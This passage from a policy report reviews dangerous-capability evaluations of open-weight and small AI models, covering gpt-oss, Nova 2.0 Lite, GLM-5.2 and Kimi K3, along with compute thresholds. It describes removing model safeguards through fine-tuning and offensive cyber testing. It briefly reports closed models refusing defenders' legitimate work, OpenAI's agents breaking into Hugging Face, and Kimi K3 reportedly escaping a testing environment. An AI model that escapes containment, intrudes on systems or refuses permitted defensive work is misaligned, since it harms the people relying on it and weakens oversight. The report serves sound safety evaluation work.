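OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. The study found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The training-data curation that six of the ten popular families mention is therefore weak evidence about what a finished model can do.

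### Cyber and self-improvement results

Training for hacking made much less difference. On professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, the improvement was within the margin of error, and the trained version remained three percentage points behind o3. OpenAI counted an exercise as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the exercises. An attacker might manage that many when searching open-source code, but not when trying to stay hidden on a live network.

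OpenAI also ran five longer exercises that required a model to carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. No model completed any of them unaided. OpenAI reports in the card that none succeeded with hints either, but Wallace and colleagues suggest that some did.

There are two plausible reasons for the small gain. The original model had never refused the cyber exercises, so removing its refusals could not help. It also tended to fail because of general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning good ideas too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on the general skills involved, and a little more hacking practice did not correct these weaknesses.

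OpenAI did not train a version of gpt-oss for AI self-improvement because it judged the model to be far from High in that category. Without such training, the model scored two percentage points below o4-mini on a test of reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's engineers.

The findings are from mid-2025 and were soon outdated as a guide to open models in general. A year later, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that a series of releases could raise the overall danger even if each added little. Google, Microsoft and Meta did not address this cumulative risk when they argued that their small models added little to what was already available.

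### The outside reviewers and their criticisms

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: METR, which evaluates AI models; SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks; and the researcher Daniel Kang. It showed them a draft of the study and details of the training data, and held a one-hour question session. The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

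SecureBio also tested the model. Its automated tests included MBCT, HPCT and VCT, which Meta later used for Muse Glimmer. On average, the versions trained for the worst case performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web access. In a wider assessment that included manual testing, SecureBio judged that gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers.

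OpenAI changed the study in response to its reviewers, in ways that could have affected the conclusion. For example, METR (2025) pressed OpenAI about ProtocolQA, which was especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High because o3 had beaten the experts on the other three biology tests OpenAI used at the time. OpenAI found that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so it corrected the test and retested every model. It also added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, which made the worst-case version more like a model that a determined attacker could build.

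METR's main criticism is that OpenAI never published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it decides case by case, considering test results, threat models and safeguards together. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. Readers can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they cannot check that o3 was below High. This matters because METR describes o3 as close to the threshold.

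METR's review also had a narrow scope. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The scope also excluded better-resourced actors. If a biotechnology start-up retrained gpt-oss extensively and published the result, others could build on a far more capable model than the one in the study. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison with the confidential draft, but it says its conclusions did not change.

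OpenAI declined some other requests, including one to rerun every test with software that generates several answers and picks the best. OpenAI had tried this on part of the cyber tests and expected little gain elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues accept that their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The "worst case" is therefore OpenAI's best estimate, which a better-funded or more inventive attacker might exceed.

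OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the trained versions had not reached the High capability level in biology or cyber. OpenAI released both models on 5 August 2025. The family earns a grade of 3, the only 3 among the open-weight models graded here. However, the researchers ran the worst-case training only on the larger model, so the assessment of the smaller one is inferred from the larger one's results.

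### Amazon's rule for new models

Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, write that Amazon requires a risk assessment of "every release" before deployment. Nova 2.0 Lite is a reasoning model that accepts text, images and video. Amazon runs the model as a service, so the company can monitor users and change the safeguards after launch.

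The framework covers three domains, each with a threshold for what Amazon calls a critical capability:

- **CBRN weapons:** the model gives a non-expert enough interactive help, beyond public sources, to reliably produce and deploy a weapon.
- **Offensive cyber operations:** the model enables a non-expert to find and exploit valuable vulnerabilities in ways that existing public tools do not allow.
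- **Automated AI research:** the model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

The rule may be narrower than "every release" suggests, because Amazon's framework refers to "frontier models developed by Amazon". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes commitments to test those models for their maximum capability before deployment and to publish information about the evaluation in connection with the launch. Senior leaders then review the evidence on safeguards before deciding whether to go ahead. Amazon calls Nova 2.0 Lite "frontier-scale", so it qualifies under either wording, but an even smaller Nova model might not.

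Amazon does not disclose Nova 2.0 Lite's training compute or the parameter and token counts needed to estimate it. The name and the existence of a larger model, Nova Premier, suggest that it is below the EU threshold, but this is only an inference, since "Lite" describes the model's position in Amazon's product range rather than its training compute.

### Nova 2.0 Lite's results

Amazon compared Nova 2.0 Lite with two models from its previous generation. The table shows the main biology and chemistry scores. For Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon used the best result from the model's three reasoning settings.

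| Test | Nova 2.0 Lite | Nova Premier | Nova 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 71% | 66% | 63% |
| ProtocolQA | 49% | 48% | 34% |
| BioLP-bench, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | 24% | 23% | 11% |
| VCT | 29% | 30% | 15% |

Nova 2.0 Lite matched or slightly beat Premier, Amazon's most capable model in July 2025, on most of these tests. It also scored higher on VCT than expert virologists, who average 22.1%. This does not place it above the CBRN threshold, since troubleshooting an experiment is only one part of making a weapon. But Amazon would have missed these results if it had assessed only its largest models, so a developer might want to test its smaller models too.

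Meta published Gemma 4 31B's scores on four of these tests, and Gemma did better than Nova 2.0 Lite on all four. The gaps are only approximate because Meta and Amazon may have used different versions of the tests. Even so, Amazon published a detailed assessment of Nova 2.0 Lite, a closed model that was probably weaker in biology and chemistry than Gemma, an open model for which Google published no such results.

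Nova 2.0 Lite answered more than 85% of questions correctly on two tests of general cybersecurity knowledge. On Cybench, it improved by 7.5% over Nova 1.0 Pro, or three of the 40 challenges if Amazon means percentage points, and most of the gain came from easy challenges. Amazon's testers then connected the model to practice networks on Hack The Box and let it work first alone, then with extra information, and finally alongside a person. They found only a marginal improvement, in cloud security, and judged the model to be below the threshold.

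Amazon tested Nova 2.0 Lite's ability to automate research with RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks. Amazon describes three attempts but gives no overall score. The model failed to repair a damaged language model because it copied parts of the wrong size. Through trial and error, it found a valid way to speed up a training program. On the third task, it designed a series of models but overlooked the training step needed for a valid answer.

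### What Nemesys Insights and METR reviewed

Nemesys Insights, an outside contractor, ran a CBRN study with nearly 800 participants. It concluded that Nova 2.0 Lite was below the overall threshold but gave meaningful help with the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by expanding its content filters and its monitoring of related topics, neither of which would apply to a downloaded model.

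Krishna and colleagues do not report how large the radiological effect was, how Nemesys divided the participants into groups, or how much help would have crossed the threshold, so readers cannot tell how close the model came to crossing it.

The study was still a large improvement on the previous one. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi et al., 2025) reports that Nemesys gave the model 120 prompts and had three experts score each answer. Premier answered 78 of the prompts directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused. Nemesys concluded that Premier had a capability necessary but not sufficient to cross the threshold for biological threats.

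METR had a more limited role in the Nova 2.0 Lite assessment. It reviewed Amazon's RE-Bench transcripts, standard benchmark scores, and information intended to rule out severe under-elicitation, and concluded from these that the model did not cross the threshold for automated research. Amazon names no outside auditor for the cyber tests.

The cyber results are also hard to interpret because Amazon sometimes presents an incomplete attack as a sign of responsible behaviour. In one challenge, Nova 2.0 Lite found a weakness but did not produce a working exploit. It may have lacked the skill, held back because of its safety training, or needed better tools. For Premier, Amazon reports that content filters blocked an exploit partway through a test, so at least some of that model's failures were due to its safeguards. OpenAI separated refusals from inability, whereas Amazon reports no test of Nova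 2.0 Lite with its safeguards removed.

Nova 2.0 Lite nevertheless receives a 3, like Meta's closed Muse Spark, because Amazon's report gives results in all three domains, with methods and baselines. It would have received a 2 if Amazon had released the weights with the same report.

### Triggers, costs and later releases

OpenAI's reason for the extra work applies to any open-weight release, however little compute it used. Amazon's policy covers any model the company considers to be at the frontier, including a small closed one. Both led to assessments of models that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably have missed. But the companies can change their policies or decide that a release does not qualify.

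Neither company has published the total cost or staff time of its assessment. The budget of at least a million dollars in OpenAI's study is what the imagined attacker would have, not what OpenAI spent. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, a million dollars would buy 500,000 chip-hours, nearly a quarter of what OpenAI used to train the larger gpt-oss model.

The published details give a rough idea of the human effort:

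| Part of the assessment | People or time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert baseline for ProtocolQA | 19 scientists with PhDs |
| OpenAI's expert baseline for TroubleshootingBench | 12 scientists with PhDs |
| Limit for carrying out METR's recommendations | 14 business days |
| Nemesys Insights' study of Nova 2.0 Lite | Nearly 800 participants |

A developer would not have to repeat all of this for every model. Expert baselines can be reused as long as the test stays the same, and a developer can run a public benchmark such as Cybench or WMDP without recruiting anyone. Large human studies and worst-case training are harder to justify for each small release, but a company could reserve them for models that do unusually well on automated tests and publish the automated results for the rest.

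Amazon has followed its practice at least twice, for Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite, and has promised reports on further Nova models as they become generally available. Nova Act, its service for building agents that operate websites, runs on a custom version of Nova 2.0 Lite, and Amazon treats the existing Nova 2.0 Lite results as "indicative" of that version. Because the custom version is adapted to act on websites, it could differ most from the original in autonomy, where Amazon's evidence consists of three described tasks and METR's review. OpenAI said it hoped other developers would use its worst-case method for future open models, but it did not commit to repeating the study for its own. These documents do not show whether either company assessed its later small releases as thoroughly.

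## What outside testers found after release

Governments, non-profits and academics have tested some of the open-weight models whose developers published no dangerous-capability results. Their tests have produced good evidence on hacking, much less on biology and very little on autonomy. Most of these groups test whichever model looks strongest at the time, so they seldom test small models.

### British tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

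The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published its first public comparison of open and closed models in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers DeepSeek's V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, the predecessor of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. AISI chose them because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model in cyber when it came out. It ran two kinds of test:

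- **Narrow tasks** each need a particular skill, such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The 70 tasks range from 18 that suit a technical person with little security experience to 8 that suit an expert with at least ten years of it. Each model had five attempts per task.
- **Cyber ranges** are simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs.

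AISI measured the lag by finding the closed model with the most similar results and counting the months between the two releases. Opus and Sonnet are Anthropic models, and GPT-5.3-Codex is OpenAI's.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| "The Last Ones" | Level with Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
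| Estimated cost of one run on the range | $46 | $1.19 |
| Training compute against 10^25 FLOP | Probably below | Probably just above |

AISI estimates the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured in internal tests of open models from January to September 2025. The newer estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which did worse on the cyber range "The Last Ones" than a seven-month-old model that was itself behind the cyber frontier. AISI gives cyber ranges less weight because it has fewer of them. A model that stalls halfway through a range may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may be bad at long tasks.

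The lag is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before an open model matches today's closed models. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability so far, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the lag of 4 to 7 months holds, an open model would reach similar ability between August and November 2026. But AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

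The tests probably understate both models' capabilities slightly, because AISI made no special effort to bring out their best performance. Refusals had little effect. V4-Pro occasionally declined a narrow task but answered after a few repeat attempts.

### American tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested more Chinese models than AISI has. In December 2025 it published the results below for Cybench and for CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark built on publicly known software vulnerabilities.

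| Model | Cybench | CVE-Bench | Training compute against 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 16.7% | 26.7% | Below |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 35.5% | 36.0% | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.0% | 36.7% | Probably below |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 40.0% | 50.5% | Below |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | 49.5% | 42.2% | Very likely below |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 (closed) | 73.5% | 65.6% | Probably above |

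DeepSeek's May update to R1 more than doubled the model's Cybench score, while the model's estimated compute stayed far below the EU threshold. A test of the January version would therefore have been a poor guide to the May version's cyber capabilities.

In April 2026, CAISI tested V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains and concluded that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. AISI put the lag at five months, but its estimate covered only narrow cyber tasks, while cyber was one of five equally weighted domains in CAISI's. On CAISI's one cyber benchmark, V4-Pro scored an estimated 32%, the same as OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5.

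CAISI combines its benchmarks with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is then:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4-Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

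According to CAISI, DeepSeek's published scores put V4-Pro only about two months behind the frontier. CAISI's own tests put the model further behind, and that estimate is more credible because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw any results. Outside testing can therefore correct a developer's account as well as fill gaps in it. However, none of CAISI's nine benchmarks measured autonomy or the ability to help with a biological weapon.

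UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3's training compute is probably above 10^25 FLOP, though nobody outside Moonshot can calculate it. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model reached step 17 on average in "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The agencies concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network is easier to attack than a well-protected real one because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

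K3 did less well on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target machine, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

### Ability and refusal in GLM-5.2

SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology. It found the model a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks, which covered knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses.

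Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. The comparison of hacking ability is therefore more reliable for GPT-5.5 than for Opus 4.7.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) helps explain the complete lack of refusals. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of its ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of work without a stated bad intention. An attacker who leaves out the motive would therefore get few refusals, even from the version Z.ai released.

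In CAISI's separate tests of ability, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available marks on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI judged its overall cyber capability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's result on narrow tasks. For biology, CAISI recorded only whether the model answered sensitive questions and how detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive questions than the American models, but SaferAI's tests are better evidence of its biology knowledge.

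According to CAISI, Z.ai had published no cyber results for GLM-5.2, so outside testers supplied them. Two months later, Z.ai published hacking scores for GLM-5.3.

Academic comparisons can mix a model's ability with how readily it complies. *CyberDualEval* (2026) gave ten models tasks that ranged from analysing a vulnerable program to writing a working attack on it. The three open-weight models had the highest success rates, at 62% to 68% on safe requests and 59% to 64% on unsafe ones. *CyberDualEval* attributes this to permissiveness as well as skill. For their capability tests, the two governments disabled the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block a request before the model answers. The closed models performed better in those tests.

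A similar problem affects *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which grades models on the risks listed in the EU's Code of Practice. One of its cyber tests rates answers on a scale from a flat refusal to a complete reply with working code, so a good grade could mean either that the model is weak at hacking or that it refuses.

Refusals also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, closed models refused to help Hugging Face with parts of its defence, and it switched to open-weight models, including GLM-5.2. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks the benefit to defenders is overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a criminal group can.

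### How measured capability changes with size

The leading Chinese models are large, even where their training compute is modest. The most systematic evidence on smaller models comes from *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. They tested five Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and five of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion.

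The researchers wanted to know how much accurate help a model would give someone with a harmful aim. Measuring this directly would need a set of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers. They knew of no such set, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They used an estimate instead:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge that the model answers correctly. Compliance is the share of 1,111 openly harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks that it agrees to answer. Accuracy is multiplied by compliance to give a score, and the "safety gap" is the difference between the released model's score and that of the same model without its safeguards.

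An invented example shows how the calculation works. It assumes that accuracy stays the same when the safeguards are gone.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | 80% |
| Compliance as released | 40% | 10% |
| Compliance without safeguards | 95% | 95% |
| Effective capability as released | 12% | 8% |
| Effective capability without safeguards | 28.5% | 76% |
| Safety gap | 16.5 points | 68 points |

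As released, the large model looks slightly safer than the small one. Without safeguards, it is far more capable.

Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap also widened with size in the real models, and that effective capability rose substantially once the safeguards were removed. Larger models contain more knowledge, so removing their safeguards exposes more. This supports using compute thresholds in general, since larger models usually take more compute to train, but it doesn't support 10^25 FLOP as the specific cutoff. Of the models tested, only Llama 3.1 405B is known to be above that level, and Qwen 2.5 72B would have needed about 23 trillion training tokens to reach it.

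The estimate is rough. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right, which makes small models look more capable than they are. Choosing the right option is also easier than writing usable instructions. The relation between size and capability holds only within families of the same generation, as the comparison of the smallest Gemma 4 model with Gemma 3 27B showed.

Dombrowski and colleagues also looked at what the developers had disclosed. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 contained a brief evaluation of requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy, which would score 0 on the scale used here. Dombrowski and colleagues write that Meta generally published no numerical results on dangerous capabilities, but this understates its reporting on Llama 3.1, which included several cyber scores.

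### Small models tested in 2026

Tests of newer models with fewer than about 40 billion parameters are rare. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's February 2026 update to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covered 13 models, and only Gemma 3 27B and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B were this small. Seed-OSS would have needed about 46 trillion training tokens to reach the EU compute threshold. A third model, Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, has 80 billion parameters but activates only 13 billion, so it would have needed about 128 trillion.

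In its Cybench exercises, the laboratory found that general reasoning correlated strongly with success at hacking. Models quickly solved easy and medium exercises but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They also tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own mistakes.

The link between reasoning and hacking is a further reason to test Gemma 4, but the laboratory finished its work on 31 January 2026, about two months before Google released that model. Meta, a competitor of Google, published the outside biology and chemistry results for Gemma 4 31B with Muse Glimmer.

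### Who gets tested, and how soon

The table lists the main outside tests, counting from the day the developer first made the model available.

| Tester and model | Domains | Time from release to publication | Developer's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, DeepSeek-R1 | Cyber, general skills, security | 253 days | None reported |
| CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking | Cyber, general skills | 36 days | None reported |
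| CAISI, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber, general skills | About a month or less | None reported; CAISI ran the model itself |
| Semgrep and Graphistry, GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 9 days or less | None reported |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | Cyber | About one month and three months | None reported |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Cyber, refusals in cyber and biology | 31 days | None needed; CAISI downloaded the weights |
| SaferAI, GLM-5.2 | Cyber, biology | About 7 to 11 weeks, judging by press coverage | None reported |
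| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | Cyber | 7 days, before the weights were public | None reported |
| Dombrowski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B | Biology, chemistry, cyber | About a year | None reported |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, Gemma 3 27B | Cyber, self-replication, AI research, deception, persuasion | About 11 months | None reported |
| Meta, Gemma 4 31B | Biology, chemistry | About four months | None reported |

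Governments have become much faster. Testing took up only part of R1's 253 days. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official writes that CAISI tested R1 within a week, but the results then sat in the Commerce Department for months. Publication still depends on political decisions. In an August 2026 letter, US congressman Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI no longer publishes its findings on how Chinese models manipulate their output.

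One benefit of open weights is that anyone with enough hardware can test a model without the developer's cooperation. But testers who work this way usually start only when everyone else can download the model too. OpenAI arranged SecureBio's work on gpt-oss before release, so that work could still have influenced the decision to publish the model.

Six groups tested GLM-5.2: the British and American institutes, SaferAI, and the security companies Semgrep, Graphistry and Irregular. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that Semgrep and Graphistry had results within nine days, and Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes its own tests. The companies' findings depend partly on the software around the model. In Graphistry's test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 exercises, while a Claude Opus model running in Graphistry's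 own tool solved 35, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*.

It is useful for several teams to check one important model, but five of the six teams dealt mainly with hacking, and smaller models released in the same months received no comparable effort. Contenders for strongest open-weight model attract testers, particularly if they are Chinese, and popularity matters less. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking even though, a month after its release, it had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss had at the same age.

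Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's Ministral models are not in the table. Outsiders have tested several Mistral models, but mostly for refusals. Companies that host other developers' models do not reliably test them. Microsoft said it had tested R1 before offering it, but its documentation now says that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", according to Just Security. The White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk reportedly cover only certain closed models.

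The price of running the tests does not explain this pattern. At the prices AISI quotes, ten runs of "The Last Ones" cost about $460 for GLM-5.2 and $12 for V4-Pro, and a small model would normally cost less. Building the exercises and paying specialists costs far more. Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would give CAISI a solid testing operation, including regular evaluations of Chinese models. But once the exercises exist, running a few on each popular small model would add little cost.

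### Why a late finding cannot lead to a recall

Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, whatever testers find later. A government ban could stop American companies from hosting the model but, as Just Security points out, could not retrieve those copies.

A finding published after release can still serve as a warning to defenders, lead hosting companies to drop a model or influence the developer's next release. But it goes out of date quickly. CAISI (2026) published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four weeks later.

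Kimi K3 is the only case in the table where testers finished before the weights were public. Moonshot offered the model through its online service on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July. They reported the completed network attack and found that K3's safeguards had not prevented it from attempting such work. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of cyber tests. Moonshot released the weights in late July as planned. According to Khanna, the model escaped from a testing environment in August.

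## What stays unknown when compute decides who is assessed

A law that uses training compute to select models for assessment leaves the rest unexamined. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a detailed case for selecting models this way, and *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues against it. Even Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and want regulators to use it only as a first filter, followed by capability tests to determine what precautions a model needs. Those tests can reveal that a selected model is harmless, but they can't reveal a dangerous model that the filter missed, because that model isn't tested.

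The case for the filter depends on five premises:

1. Models trained with more compute are more capable.
2. More capable models pose greater risks.
3. Developers and regulators can know a model's compute before release.
4. Tests of larger models put an upper limit on what smaller ones can do.
5. Testing every model would cost too much.

### Compute and capability

The link between compute and capability rests on measured scaling laws. As training compute grows, a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls along a predictable curve, and models with lower loss usually do better on practical tasks. Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game. A developer can deliberately make a model do badly on a benchmark, but the developer can't cut compute without making the model worse if the design and training method stay the same.

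Hooker replies that scaling laws predict loss far better than they predict particular skills, and that researchers often derive these laws from fewer than 100 models. Training methods also keep improving. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, the best daily score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. The leaderboard measured general ability, so the scores don't show that small models had become dangerous.

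Heim and Koessler accepted that better methods would weaken the link between compute and capability, but expected this to happen gradually. By May 2025, a DeepSeek model had matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the compute. Compute is still a fair guide to the relative ability of models built at about the same time with similar methods, but a fixed legal threshold is the same for models from 2023 and 2026.

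Developers can also save training compute by building on earlier models or by letting a model run for longer when people use it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates the savings, but from experiments that were not designed to measure them.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute |
|---|---|
| Reusing an existing model, for instance by distillation | Up to about 10 times |
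| Enlarging a trained model instead of starting again | 20% to 76% |
| 100 to 1,000 times more computation at use | About 100 times |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more computation at use, for mathematics and coding | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

If distillation cut training compute tenfold, a developer that needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model from scratch could get similar capabilities with 3 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold. Distillation suits small models particularly well. *Scale or Reason?* (2025), which examined models of up to 14 billion parameters, reports that at this size reinforcement learning typically gives worse results than distillation and costs substantially more. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give developers another reason to use less compute, although the price of chips is already a strong one.

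Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for extra computation at use. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra computation at use

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual computation would score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it would perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. By the same rule, a model with Gemma 3 27B's estimated training compute would need about eight times the usual computation to perform like one trained with compute at the EU threshold.

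The rule has limits. Ord points out that many techniques eventually stop benefiting from more computation. The user also has to pay for the computation, which makes an open-weight model that depends on it less attractive to attackers. Still, an attacker with one valuable target could spend heavily on a few tasks.

### From capability to risk

More capable models can do more harm when misused, and more people come to rely on them. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that risk also depends on the number and skill of attackers and on how well society defends itself. Hooker adds that two models trained with the same compute can pose different risks if only one has had safety training. That objection is weaker for open-weight models, because their safeguards can be removed. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that thousands of versions with the safeguards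 deliberately removed are available on Hugging Face.

Specialised training is a bigger problem for the premise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, so a model adapted for hacking or virology has almost the same FLOP count as the original. The effect of such training varies by domain. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to simulate the worst case, the model improved considerably in biology but hardly at all in hacking.

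Models built only for biology differ even more from the general pattern. Heim and Koessler estimate that these models need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and that the quality of their data matters much more. A US executive order, since revoked, therefore set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker notes that one model used six times that much compute but did not clearly pose more risk than its predecessors. A developer could also have avoided this threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

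Users can also give a model new knowledge without training it. Hooker points out that a search tool, or a long prompt containing whole documents, can supply sensitive biological information that the model never learned.

### What developers and regulators know before release

The claim that compute is known in advance is the best supported. Developers plan large training runs carefully and can estimate the compute from the model's design and the amount of data. A cloud provider can verify the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, so few developers would use that much by accident.

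Unlike training compute, capabilities are hard to forecast, and developers can measure them only once training is under way. This matters more for rules about training, such as security against theft, than for assessments before release, when the developer already has a model to test.

What counts as training compute is less settled. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1% more compute and many people may fine-tune the same model. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The choice could matter for models close to the EU threshold, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

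Once people share and modify a model, nobody keeps a running total of the compute used to train it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies may not disclose, or even track, exactly how much compute they use.

### Inferring a small model's limits from a larger one

Google relied on tests of a stronger model for Gemma 3, Meta did so for parts of Muse Glimmer's assessment, and OpenAI did so for the smaller gpt-oss model. Compute thresholds depend on similar reasoning, since a regulator that finds the largest models harmless has some grounds for not worrying about the rest. The inference is sound under four conditions:

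- The two models come from the same generation, with similar data and training methods.
- The smaller model has had no special training in the relevant domain that the larger one lacked.
- The testers got at least as much out of the larger model as users could get out of the smaller one, including by removing refusals and allowing long computation.
- The larger model turned out to be harmless.

Within a model family, the first condition usually holds, and Dombrowski and colleagues found that capability rose with size. There are exceptions, such as Llama 3.1 70B, which did better than the 405B model in simulated phishing. The inference often fails across generations. For example, the smallest Gemma 4 model and Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite roughly matched the previous generation's top models on several tests.

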